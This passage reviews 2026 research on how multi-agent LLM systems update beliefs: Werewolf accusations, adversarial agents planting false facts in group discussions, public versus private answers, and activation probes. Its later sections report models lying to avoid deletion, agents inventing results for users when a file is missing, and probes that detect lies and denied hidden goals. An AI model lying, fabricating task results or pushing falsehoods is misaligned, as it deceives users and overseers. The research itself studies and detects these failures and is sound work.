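Seven open-weight models first played 200 seven-player games, each with two werewolves. These games contained 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. A model was then given everything that one surviving village player could see just before such a message, and it rated the accuser and the target from −3 (firmly on the village side) to +3 (firmly a wolf). Next it received the message and its own earlier ratings, and reported how far its belief about each player had shifted, again from −3 to +3. Because the games were already over, every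 model judged the same messages.

The main evaluation covered 40 configurations of 29 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. In a smaller preliminary run, Yang and colleagues tested six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Larger models were better at telling wolves from village players before the message arrived. The gap between their average ratings of the two groups was 0.80 in the smallest models, about 1.3 in those above 10 billion parameters, and 2.01 in the closed models.

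After a direct accusation, the 40 configurations raised their suspicion of the target by 0.98 if the accuser was on the village side and by 0.74 if it was a wolf. Softer expressions of suspicion had about half that effect. The next table groups the results for wolf accusers by how the model had rated the accuser beforehand. "Trusted" means a rating of −3 or −2, and "distrusted" means +2 or +3.

| Change in suspicion | Up to 4 billion parameters | 30 billion or more | Six closed models |
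|---|---|---|---|
| Of the target, accuser trusted | +0.72 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| Of the target, accuser neutral | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| Of the target, accuser distrusted | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
| Of the accuser, accuser trusted | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| Of the accuser, accuser neutral | −0.48 | −0.25 | +0.43 |
| Of the accuser, accuser distrusted | −0.56 | +0.47 | +0.87 |

### Which shifts are mistakes

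In the earlier worked example of an accusation, suspicion of the target should rise if the listener puts the accuser's honesty above about 0.43, and fall otherwise. The Werewolf data allow a similar estimate. Yang and colleagues give separate averages for true and false accusations, and comparing these with the overall averages reveals roughly how common each was. About two thirds of the village players' accusations named a real wolf, compared with about one in eight of the wolves'. If p is the listener's probability, after hearing the message, that the accuser is on the village side, the chance that the target is a wolf is about

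0.65p + 0.12(1 − p).

At the start of a game, two of a village player's six companions are wolves, so its suspicion of each should be one third. The formula gives a higher value when p is above 0.40. It gives 0.60 when the accuser is probably honest (p = 0.9) and 0.23 when the accuser is probably a wolf (p = 0.2).

Across the 40 configurations, the models' suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 when an accuser they trusted was on the village side and by 0.96 when it was a wolf. Yang and colleagues interpret this as accepting an accusation without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or deceptive. However, a model doesn't know which of the players it trusts is a wolf. If it trusts two accusers equally, it should respond about equally to both, unless something in the wolf's message reveals its role. Any mistake came earlier, when the model decided to trust the wolf.

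A rise of 0.96 could still be too large, but its size can't be checked against Bayes' rule because the ratings are not probabilities.

Accusations from distrusted players are a better test. A listener that is fairly sure the accuser is a wolf should become less suspicious of the target. The largest open models did so slightly and the closed models did so clearly, while the smallest models became more suspicious, by an average of 0.30. A single increase could be sensible, for instance if the accuser pointed to a vote that everyone could check, but an average increase over many messages is probably a mistake.

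Updating in the right direction doesn't help a listener that has misjudged the accuser. When the closed models distrusted an accuser who was on the village side, they lowered their suspicion of the target by 0.46 and raised their suspicion of the accuser by 1.14. Judging by the averages for the open models, at least half of those accusations were true. Noor and Yang's model predicts this entrenchment, in which a listener takes disagreement as a reason to distrust the source further.

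A wolf under suspicion could exploit the same response by accusing its partner. Among the largest open models, an accusation from a distrusted wolf lowered suspicion of the target by 0.29 when the target was the other wolf and by 0.10 when it was a village player.

The shifts in suspicion of the accuser are harder to judge. In the worked example, trust in the accuser hardly changed until the facts came out. In a real game, a listener has some reason to trust the accuser more if it already suspects the target, and less if it believes the target is innocent. The published averages combine these cases. The smallest models' response to distrusted accusers still looks wrong, because a wolf can easily make an accusation to appear helpful, so accusing someone should do little to clear the accuser.

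The method may affect the numbers too. Yang and colleagues gave each model its own earlier ratings so that it would focus on the new message instead of reassessing the whole game, but they acknowledge that this could anchor the model to those ratings. Asking a model how far its belief has shifted may also suggest that it should have shifted, although "no change" was the most common answer at every model size. Replacing the accusation with a harmless remark would show how much the ratings drift without an accusation. The results for closed models look best, but they come from only six models in the preliminary run.

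### Showing agents a running estimate of the roles

If models struggle to combine what players say with how far to trust them, a program could help. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, all with one DeepSeek model. For each agent, a program estimated the probability that every other player held each role. It revised the estimates after claims, votes and deaths, giving more weight to claims from players the agent had reason to believe. In some games, the agents' prompts included a summary of the estimates, such as the top suspects, with a warning that it was not the truth. Gao and colleagues call the estimates beliefs, although the model didn't form them.

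The main comparison used the same 200 random seeds with and without the summaries. The village won 20.5 per cent of games without them and 39.0 per cent with them, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

One decision that clearly changed with summaries was the witch's use of poison. The witch is a village player who can choose to poison one player, and poisoning another village player helps the wolves. Without summaries, witches used poison in 29 games and hit a village player in 22 of them. With summaries, they used it in 11 games and hit a village player in 4. They poisoned seven wolves in each condition, so witches with summaries held back more often but did not catch more wolves.

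It is unclear whether the information itself caused the improvement, and Gao and colleagues do not claim that it did. The agents' choices matched the top suspect only about 21 per cent of the time, although a summary can help without determining the choice. When only the village side received summaries, the top suspect was a wolf 49 per cent of the time, a small advantage over the roughly 37.5 per cent expected from a random guess.

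The village won 25.3 per cent of games when only its own players saw the summaries and 31.3 per cent when only the wolves did, the reverse of what would be expected if the summaries helped whoever had them. With 150 games in each condition, that six-point gap could easily be luck. The researchers also repeated the main condition, in which everyone saw the summaries, while running more games at once. The village won 30.0 per cent of those 100 games, compared with 39.0 per cent originally, even though the agents and rules were the same and no calls to the model failed in either set. Chance could explain that gap as well.

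Telling agents more firmly to follow the estimates had little effect. Their choices matched the top suspect in 28 per cent of cases instead of 25, and the village won slightly less often, though the difference was not significant. The top suspect was often barely ahead of the next, so insisting on it would require agents to act on weak evidence.

Part of the 18-point difference may come from the prompt itself, because the agents without summaries had a prompt written for agents with them, with only the contents removed. Sarker and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their negotiations by giving some agents random trust scores. Gao and colleagues similarly propose keeping the summaries in Werewolf but shuffling the probabilities, and adding a baseline prompt that never mentioned beliefs. If the village still won about 39 per cent of games with shuffled probabilities, the improvement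 couldn't have come from knowing who the likely wolves were.

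## Group discussions of factual questions

When agents discuss a factual question, such as where a painter was born, none of them gains from a wrong answer unless an experimenter has planted an agent to argue for one. In Werewolf, by contrast, some players win by lying, so the others have good reason to doubt an accusation. Factual discussions therefore show how agents with no motive to deceive respond to what others claim.

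### A false answer in a group of ten

Huang and colleagues took 143 questions from three public question sets and paired each true answer with a false one of the same kind, such as another city. They kept only questions that a screening model often got right and almost never answered with the chosen false answer. Ten agents discussed each question for 16 rounds, each speaking once per round. None, one or three of them were adversarial, told to argue confidently for the false answer and push back politely against doubt. The ordinary agents' prompts gave them a name, a trait such as "librarian" and an instruction to speak naturally, but did not warn them or ask them to check facts.

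When no agent was adversarial, an average of 0.6 per cent of ordinary agents across six models privately gave the false answer at the end. The average rose to 44.8 per cent with one adversarial agent and 60.5 per cent with three.

The condition without an adversarial agent matters because models often change their answers without any outside influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o changed many of its answers after seeing other agents' answers. In 55.1 per cent of those cases, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. That instability can't explain the results here, because it would rarely lead to the particular false answer that the adversarial agents were promoting.

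Most of the change happened early. With three adversarial agents, five of the six models reached half their final rate after one round, so the effect doesn't depend on long repetition. Knowing the correct answer beforehand did not reliably protect a model. Tencent's Hy3-preview and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85 per cent of one question set correctly before the discussion. After discussion with three adversarial agents, Hy3 gave the false answer on 25 per cent of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS on 80 per cent.

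### One turn, in private and in public

One question was where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer was Amsterdam, but three adversarial agents argued for Orchies. An ordinary agent called Grace, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, privately answered "Orchies" before the second round. It then said in the chat that many participants had come across Amsterdam as the birthplace, praised the others' confidence in Orchies, and asked what might explain the discrepancy. After the round, it privately answered "Orchies" again and added that many sources wrongly gave Amsterdam.

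A second language model, acting as judge, labelled Grace's chat message as hedging. Anyone reading only the chat would probably have thought Grace was undecided.

The next table compares private answers with public stances in the discussions with three adversarial agents. It covers "exposed" turns, which are messages an ordinary agent wrote after at least one adversarial agent had spoken.

| Public stance towards the false claim | When the private answer was false | When the private answer was true |
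|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Hedged or avoided the subject | 57.8% | about 36% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% | 61.9% |

Overall, agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent of exposed turns and publicly endorsed it in 19.7 per cent. To rule out changes of mind between speaking and answering, Huang and colleagues looked at agents that spoke first or last in a round and paired their messages with private answers so that no other message came between the two. In these pairs, agents still hedged or avoided the subject in 54 to 56 per cent of the turns where their private answer was false.

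### Silence and hedging are not lies

Judged by private answers, a message is insincere only if it contradicts the speaker's own private answer. In the table, this happens when an agent rejects a claim it privately accepts or endorses one it privately rejects. Multiplying the averages shows that these two cases make up at most about 5 per cent of exposed turns. Some of these messages were probably sincere too, because agents that switched to the false answer during a round were more likely to have rejected it in the chat than agents that held it throughout.

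So the transcript was misleading mainly because of what agents left out. Huang and colleagues call a false private answer that an agent doesn't endorse in the chat "hidden infection", but there is little sign that the agents were hiding anything. The prompts encouraged agents to compare views and ask questions, but never required them to state an answer. An agent that agrees with a point someone has already made also has less to add than one that disagrees, which may partly explain why agents with the true answer took a clear position more often than agents with the false one.

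As with the traders who withheld their facts, the simplest remedy is to ask, which someone monitoring the group can do in private.

### Why the true answer was poorly defended

Agents that still privately gave the true answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9 per cent of their turns. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the instruction to chat naturally is one likely cause, and training that rewards agreeable replies may be another.

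Failing to object may also have made agents more likely to switch to the false answer themselves. Among agents that spoke first in a round and had held the true answer until then, 1.8 per cent gave the false answer after publicly rejecting the claim, compared with 27.8 per cent after publicly endorsing it. Agents that endorsed the claim may have been less sure to begin with, so this doesn't show that the public endorsement caused the switch.

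The false answer also spread between ordinary agents. An agent without it had a 9 per cent chance of adopting it in the next round if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66 per cent chance if at least five did. Some of this difference is probably due to the questions, since a more plausible falsehood would persuade more agents in every round. But agents may also have mistaken each persuaded agent for an independent source, as they did with second-hand accusations in hidden-role games.

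Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, include both silence and self-persuasion in a simple model of discussion. In their model, a group can overturn a wrong initial majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below

c* = γ / (γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and a is the rate at which they come to accept an answer they have stated. If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, for example, c* is 0.4, so discussion can't rescue the group if agents withhold more than 40 per cent of their dissent.

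Their experiments fit the model's prediction that discussion helps less as withholding rises, and telling agents not to withhold dissent made discussion help more. Huang and colleagues did not test this instruction. It might help the ordinary agents in their study, although the groups started with few false answers and included adversarial agents that never stopped arguing.

### Ten agents compared with two

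If ordinary agents corrected one another, a single adversarial agent should do less damage in a group of ten, where it writes a tenth of the messages, than in a pair, where it writes half. The table shows how often ordinary agents ended with the false answer on the same questions in both settings.

| Model | Alone with the adversarial agent | In a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 45.9% |
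| Mistral Small 3.2 | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Average | 45.6% | 39.3% |

The average difference of 6.3 points was not statistically significant, but it averages over large effects in opposite directions. The presence of other agents protected GPT-OSS and apparently harmed Gemini. The figures for individual models are rough because each one in the middle column is based on only 30 conversations.

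Agents who stayed silent and converts who spread the claim would both weaken the protection that a larger group provides. The agents also shared one model, so a question that one found difficult was probably difficult for the rest.

### Does a private answer show a belief?

Agents were asked to answer the private question using both their own knowledge and the group's discussion, so a false answer might only summarise the discussion. To check this, Huang and colleagues went back to saved transcripts and asked agents the question in other ways.

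| What the agent had to give | False answers at the end, three adversarial agents |
|---|---|
| An answer based on its knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The answer it believed itself | 53.1% |
| The answer it believed itself, with its own messages unmarked | 53.9% |
| The answer the group had settled on | 61.5% |

When asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1 per cent of cases. Hiding which messages were their own made almost no difference, so the agents weren't just trying to be consistent with what they had said. They could also distinguish the question about their own view from the question about what the group had settled on. Of the agents that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7 per cent gave the true one as their own.

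This is good evidence that the answers were more than summaries. It doesn't show a lasting change, because the discussion was still in the prompt each time and the model had not changed. Without the transcript, the model would presumably answer as it did before.

A harder test would be to ask Grace a question that depends on the answer, such as which country the painter's birthplace is in today. "France" would suggest that Grace had used the claim about Orchies in its reasoning, while "the Netherlands" would suggest that it had only copied the name. Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, as the next section describes.

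An agent can form a false belief in this way without reasoning badly. If it is unsure of an obscure birthplace and has no reason to suspect anyone, it may sensibly defer to three confident speakers.

### Public agreement without private change

Agents in other experiments showed the opposite pattern, going along with others in public but disagreeing in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two agents spent five rounds debating a decision, such as whether to promote an employee. On each turn, an agent also gave an off-the-record answer that the other agent never saw. In some conditions, the prompt gave one agent a reason to avoid open disagreement, such as a debt to a sponsor.

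That agent's two answers differed in 39.9 per cent of turns under this pressure and in 2.8 per cent without it. The confidential question appeared in both conditions, so asking it was not enough to produce the higher rate under pressure. That rate was above 90 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one off-the-record answer, an agent said it had sided with the committee out of respect for its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat such answers only as what the model writes for a different audience, not as its true beliefs.

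*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in discussions of social norms, such as a return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them a private objection and told them they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of these dissenters didn't oppose the norm in public. Removing the instruction to fit in and the suggestion that others supported the norm lowered the range only slightly, to 52–92 per cent.

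The earlier *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* is often cited for the same pattern, but its results are mixed. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents with assigned nationalities debate questions about international relations. They report that many agents returned to their original opinions when asked privately afterwards, but 46 per cent of lone dissenters had changed their private answer, mostly to the group's position. In groups that agreed from the start, 15 per cent of agents also changed, so perhaps 30 of the 46 percentage points came from being outnumbered.

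Several differences in design could explain why the results conflict.

| Study | Source of the agent's initial view | Stated reason to agree in public | Timing of private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Model's training | None | Before the discussion and after every round |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Role in the prompt | Sponsor, funding or career | On every turn |
| YS | Objection in the prompt | Authority and wish to fit in | Before the discussion |
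| Baltaji and colleagues | Nationality in the prompt | None | Before and after the discussion |

The most important difference is probably where the agents' initial views came from. Ghaffarizadeh's agents saw their role again every time they answered off the record, which reminded them of their original position. An ordinary agent in the birthplace discussion had no such reminder, and its only text about the question was the discussion itself.

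Other agents also influenced participants differently in the promotion and birthplace discussions. A sponsor's preference gives an agent a reason to agree in public but is weak evidence of whether an employee deserves promotion. A confident statement about a birthplace looks like evidence, and the agents discussing it had no stated reason to please anyone.

In YS's experiment, the agents answered the private question before the discussion, so their answers can't show whether they changed their minds during it. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity. By that rule, agents that privately held the true birthplace would have "conformed" in about 38 per cent of their turns, although they endorsed the false claim in only 2.3 per cent.

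GPT-OSS-120B took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. On one question set, it privately gave up most of the facts it had known, but under social pressure its public and off-the-record answers differed in only 12 to 13 per cent of turns. Conforming in public and changing its mind in private therefore seem to be a model's responses to a particular setting, not fixed traits. Researchers could test which difference between the settings matters most by giving the birthplace agents a sponsor who favoured Orchies, or by writing the true answer into their prompts.

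### Roles, models and networks

In the discussions described so far, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) varied the models, the roles and who could see whom. In its simulation, CoevolveSim, 48 agents judged whether a medical statement, such as that a certain drug treats asthma, was correct, incorrect or neither. They then revised their answers over ten rounds. Each agent saw only its neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and the agents didn't write to one another.

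All the models had 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3 family. One was a general model, and 14 had extra training in fields such as medicine or mathematics. Across 2,560 runs, the study measured consensus as the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

Giving copies of the general model different roles, such as "chemist", made individual agents change their answers more, but they often changed back. Consensus rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, which was not significant. Adding the specialist models raised consensus by 17 to 19 points, and matching each specialist with the right role made no detectable difference.

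The comparison partly reflects different starting points. Groups that ran on one model nearly always agreed from the start, so their agreement could hardly increase, while groups with specialists began at about 70 per cent agreement. But the high initial agreement in single-model groups also shows that role labels add little variety. The "librarian" and the "engineer" in the birthplace discussions were probably much less independent than their names suggest.

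Network structure had a smaller effect. Adding specialists raised consensus somewhat more in networks with random links than in networks where agents mostly saw a cluster of neighbours. A statistical model that used only each agent's current answer and the overall share of each answer reproduced how consensus developed well, and using neighbours' answers instead of the overall shares didn't improve it. Network structure mattered far more in El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, where agents who knew about missing messages had reason to worry about what others would do.

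Consensus scores also do not measure accuracy, since a group that agrees on a wrong answer scores as highly as one that agrees on the right one.

### Weighting claims by their source

A system could reduce the damage by giving less weight to unreliable agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) tested a method that weights agents by credibility. On one benchmark, the method kept accuracy near 31 per cent with one to four adversarial agents, while simpler methods never exceeded 24 per cent.

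Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the painter was born in Amsterdam, with Orchies the only alternative, and another agent says "Orchies". If the listener thinks the speaker is right 60 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence in Amsterdam to 86 per cent. If it thinks the speaker is right 96 per cent of the time, its confidence falls to 27 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how the listener estimates the speaker's reliability.

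Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that stores a probability for each possible answer and updates it in this way. On part of a benchmark of ordinary conversations, the method did no better than keeping the most recent statement. On a test with contradictory and outdated statements, it scored 100 when it had a reliability estimate for each statement, while keeping the most recent one scored 67.

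The memory estimated reliability from wording, however, and a confidently phrased falsehood received a score of 0.96. Singh therefore capped the score according to where a statement came from:

reliability = min(score for source, score for wording).

If an unknown participant has a source score of 0.5, confident wording can't raise its reliability above 0.5. With this cap, a flood of false entries never changed the stored answer, but it always did with simple baselines.

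The cap works only if the system can trace each claim to its original source, even after trusted agents have repeated it. Singh describes this requirement but did not implement it. Tracing would be essential in the birthplace discussions, where ordinary agents soon repeated the adversarial agents' claim. Even with tracing, some accurate reports would still be unsafe to rely on. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can also mislead one another by choosing which true statements to share.

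Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the language models unchanged and adding a separate controller that tracks how reliable each agent is and decides which one to consult. They warn that messages may not be independent evidence. In the example above, a listener that treated 16 repetitions by the 60 per cent reliable speaker as separate evidence would be only about 1 per cent sure of Amsterdam, instead of 86 per cent.

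Their proposal, which they have not tested as a complete system, also needs measurable outcomes to keep the reliability estimates accurate. In programming, the controller can check whether code passes its tests. A group discussing an obscure birthplace may never get such feedback, and Sobel's patient liar could still earn a high score on the questions that are checked.

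## Measurements inside the model

In the earlier experiments, a model generates its plans, trust scores and private answers in the same way as its public messages, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A seller agent that writes "I'll exaggerate to get the sale" in its scratchpad gives a plausible reason for exaggerating, but it might have exaggerated without that reason or for a different one.

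### Decisions that come before the reasons

Researchers can look for a decision in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next token. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded activations just before models began their written reasoning and used them to predict the final answer. On most tasks, the predictions had an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Altering the activations often changed the answer, which suggests that these early activations helped produce it.

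In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found the same for decisions about whether to use a software tool. Altering activations reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of these decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often supported the new decision, even though the intervention had caused it.

Reasoning sometimes comes early enough to affect a model's decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a case in which activations predicted the decision hardly better than the text alone until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, with an AUC of at most 0.68. By the end, the AUC was 0.976. But activations recorded after the reasoning may just contain a copy of the explanation, so they are poor evidence that the stated reason existed beforehand.

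A plan can also influence an agent's action without reflecting an intention the agent already had. In the announcement games, each agent's later prompts included its plan, so "stated premeditation" may partly measure agents' tendency to follow text they had just written.

### How to train and test a probe

An internal probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates some quantity from a model's activations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes to recover facts that a player has to infer, such as how often its opponent plays action A. They did this in four steps:

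1. Run the model through thousands of games in which the experimenters know the hidden fact.
2. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks its action. At one layer of the model, these form a list of thousands of numbers, h.
3. Find the weights W and constant b for which Wh + b best predicts the hidden fact, without changing the model.
4. Choose the layer and other settings on a second set of games, then measure accuracy on a third.

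The probe is deliberately simple because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself from observations stored in the activations. The researchers would then be measuring the probe's ability instead of the model's.

Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate an "internal belief". This estimate is different from the reported beliefs in the earlier experiments, and the term doesn't imply that the model uses the information.

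### Better estimates than the models report

The three main models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the matrix games, the model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The poker variant has three players and 20 cards. In The Chameleon, the only game that involves anything like cheap talk, three of four players know a secret word, and everyone gives a one-word clue before voting on who doesn't know it.

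For comparison, the researchers asked each model about the same facts in words.

| Game | What the model has to infer | More accurate source |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Opponent's strategy | Probe |
| Matrix games | Equilibrium strategies | Probe |
| Poker | Opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who lacks the secret word | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Verbal report |

The last row isn't a fair test of probes because the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe on so many unordered words. Instead, they compared the activations with the model's own numerical representation of each word.

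The other comparisons favour the probes, which learned from many labelled games while the models answered without examples. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game information. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium strategies, so the model must have done some of the calculation. A nonlinear predictor trained on the same information would be a harder test.

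The prompts also asked for only an answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, gave more accurate verbal reports in almost every setting. Outside researchers can't record these models' activations, so it is unclear how much of this "observation–belief gap" the models still have.

Both kinds of estimate became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. In the larger models, probes identified which of two opponent types the model faced with more than 75 per cent accuracy when each type had one stated strategy. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type's strategy also depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue". A listener judging an accusation similarly has to combine inferences about the claim and the accuser's reliability.

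### Updates that become too small

Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28 per cent of the time and the other 63 per cent. An agent thinks the two types are equally likely, then sees the opponent play A. The odds that the opponent is the second type should rise from 1:1 to 2.25:1 (0.63/0.28), which raises the probability from 50 to 69 per cent.

Sobotka and colleagues measure such changes on a logarithmic scale:

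actual update = ln(odds after) − ln(odds before)

Bayesian update = ln(chance of the action under one type ÷ chance under the other)

In the example, the Bayesian update is ln 2.25, or 0.81. An agent that moves only to 60 per cent has updated by 0.41, half the correct amount.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between actual and Bayesian updates across many games at the same round. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the actual updates, so an agent whose updates are always half as large as they should be still scores a perfect 1. The slope of the line fitted to actual updates against Bayesian ones does reflect their size, and would be 0.5 for that agent.

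In early rounds, the beliefs decoded by the probes followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the verbal reports did. The coefficient for the decoded beliefs then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's slope in the matrix games began near 1 and later fell below it, as the model increasingly under-reacted to new evidence rather than updating in the wrong direction. Verbal reports from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less consistent, but more slowly.

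An agent that doubts the prompt's description of its opponent should update less, as in Noor and Yang's model, but constant doubt wouldn't explain updates that start at the right size and then shrink. Imprecise measurement may also contribute to the shrinking. In the example, a perfect Bayesian would typically be about 98 per cent sure after 15 rounds against the second type. Another A should raise this only to about 99 per cent, a change which a probe may not detect.

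The benchmark also differs between games. In poker and The Chameleon, the "Bayesian" update is calculated from the models' own probabilities of making each bet or giving each clue, so the coefficient measures how consistent belief updates are with the way those models play.

### Good estimates and poor play

Sobotka and colleagues measured how well the models used this information by calculating what each would have earned in the matrix games if it had always chosen the best action given its decoded belief. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama scored 34 but would have scored about 97 by acting on its decoded beliefs. The researchers call this shortfall the "belief–action gap".

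The 95 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the calculation uses the probability the model gives each action. A model that picks the best action with probability 0.99 could still gain by raising that probability to 1. Counting only the model's most likely action should reduce the number of games in which the model could gain, but doing so didn't change the overall conclusion.

A larger problem is that many of these games don't require a belief about the opponent. The researchers drew payoffs at random, so in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare payoffs, regardless of how well it uses its beliefs. Reporting the other half of the games separately would measure the gap better.

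Some of the lost payoff came from Llama's bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best action, but it was much less decisive when the best action was B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the bias followed the letter A, not the option listed first.

Putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably and reduced the letter preference, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. The negotiators who received trust scores without guidance had a similar difficulty, though it may be smaller for newer models in simple games. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by acting on its own verbal reports in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three.

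### Decodable information may go unused

A probe can recover information that doesn't affect the model's choice. The laptop seller's prompt contains the inspection report, so a probe could probably recover "poor" even from a seller that calls every laptop excellent without using the report.

Sobotka and colleagues ran several checks on their probes.

| Check | Result | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
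| Simple predictor using raw game information | Near chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type | The probe does all the inference |
| More flexible probe | Accuracy also falls when the model must combine inferences | The simple probe misses information stored in a more complex form |
| Length of a code for the correct answers, given the activations | Up to 1.85 times shorter than without them | The probe learns the answers from its training labels alone |
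| Probes at every layer | The hidden fact is still decodable near the final layer | The information disappears before the model acts |

These checks are good evidence that the information is present, but they can't show that the model uses it. To test that, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × probe weights.

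Researchers might push Llama's activations towards "the opponent usually plays A" and then compare its choices with those it makes when the opponent really does usually play A.

In the matrix games, steering brought the models' choices closer to this comparison in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Steering did about as well as chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the secret word in The Chameleon. The model may make little use of the information, or it may use a representation that the probe's weights only partly match.

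Sobotka and colleagues reply that the gap exists either way, because the model had accurate information in an accessible form and still chose badly. This is a reasonable defence of the payoff result, although the problem with games that need no belief remains. It doesn't justify saying that the model "believed" the decoded estimate in the sense needed to call a contrary statement a lie.

One of their own results shows that a model's choices can improve even as probe accuracy falls. Probes were least able to identify the opponent's type when the prompt described the two types only by their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best action 94 per cent of the time in that version, more often than in the easier ones. It may have worked directly from the opponent's past actions and the payoffs, without first identifying the type.

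### Detecting lies from activations

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, told the reasoning model QwQ-32B that it would be deleted if it told the truth and kept running if it lied. It lied at least 60 per cent of the time in every category of factual question. The researchers compared its activations on 400 statements with and without the threat and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. A classifier using that direction detected deception with 89 per cent accuracy.

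The classifier may have partly detected the threat. The test prompts either contained the threat or merely allowed the model to lie, and the model never lied when it was merely allowed to. Steering gives better evidence that the direction was related to lying. Adding the direction to the activations under the permissive prompt raised the rate of lying from 0 to 40 per cent. In some of these runs, the model settled on the honest answer in its written reasoning and then gave the false one.

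Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- earlier text in the conversation clearly supports it;
- the model says it once the pressure to lie is gone;
- the model's training required it to learn it.

The first resembles a comparison with the private signal, and the second a comparison with the private answer.

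The researchers collected 163,016 conversations, half with a knowing falsehood and half without, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Each conversation could be classified from its text, sometimes with the help of well-known facts. Many ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The hardest tests used lies that nobody could detect from the text. In one test, two specially trained models each denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one and a lie for the other, but the transcripts had the same structure. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. With a threshold set on other data, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

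If only 2 per cent of messages were lies, most of the messages it flagged would still be honest. Language-model judges have the same problem.

Probes of this kind also aren't designed to detect misleading truths or intent, so they would miss most of the vague statements in the Among Us games and most of the hedging in the birthplace discussions. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and notes that detectors' accuracy varies with the setting and the type of lie.

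Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for signs of deception before it happened. They gave Qwen3-14B agents tasks they couldn't complete properly, for instance because a file was missing. Some agents invented results for the user, though nobody had told them to deceive. Activations from before the first visibly honest or deceptive step predicted which agents would do so, with an AUC of about 0.9. Steering made 56 per cent of a selected group of deceptive runs honest. But the early signal might mean only that an agent has stopped looking for the file, which would make a later false report more likely even if the agent had no plan to deceive at that point.

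### Agents that communicate with each other

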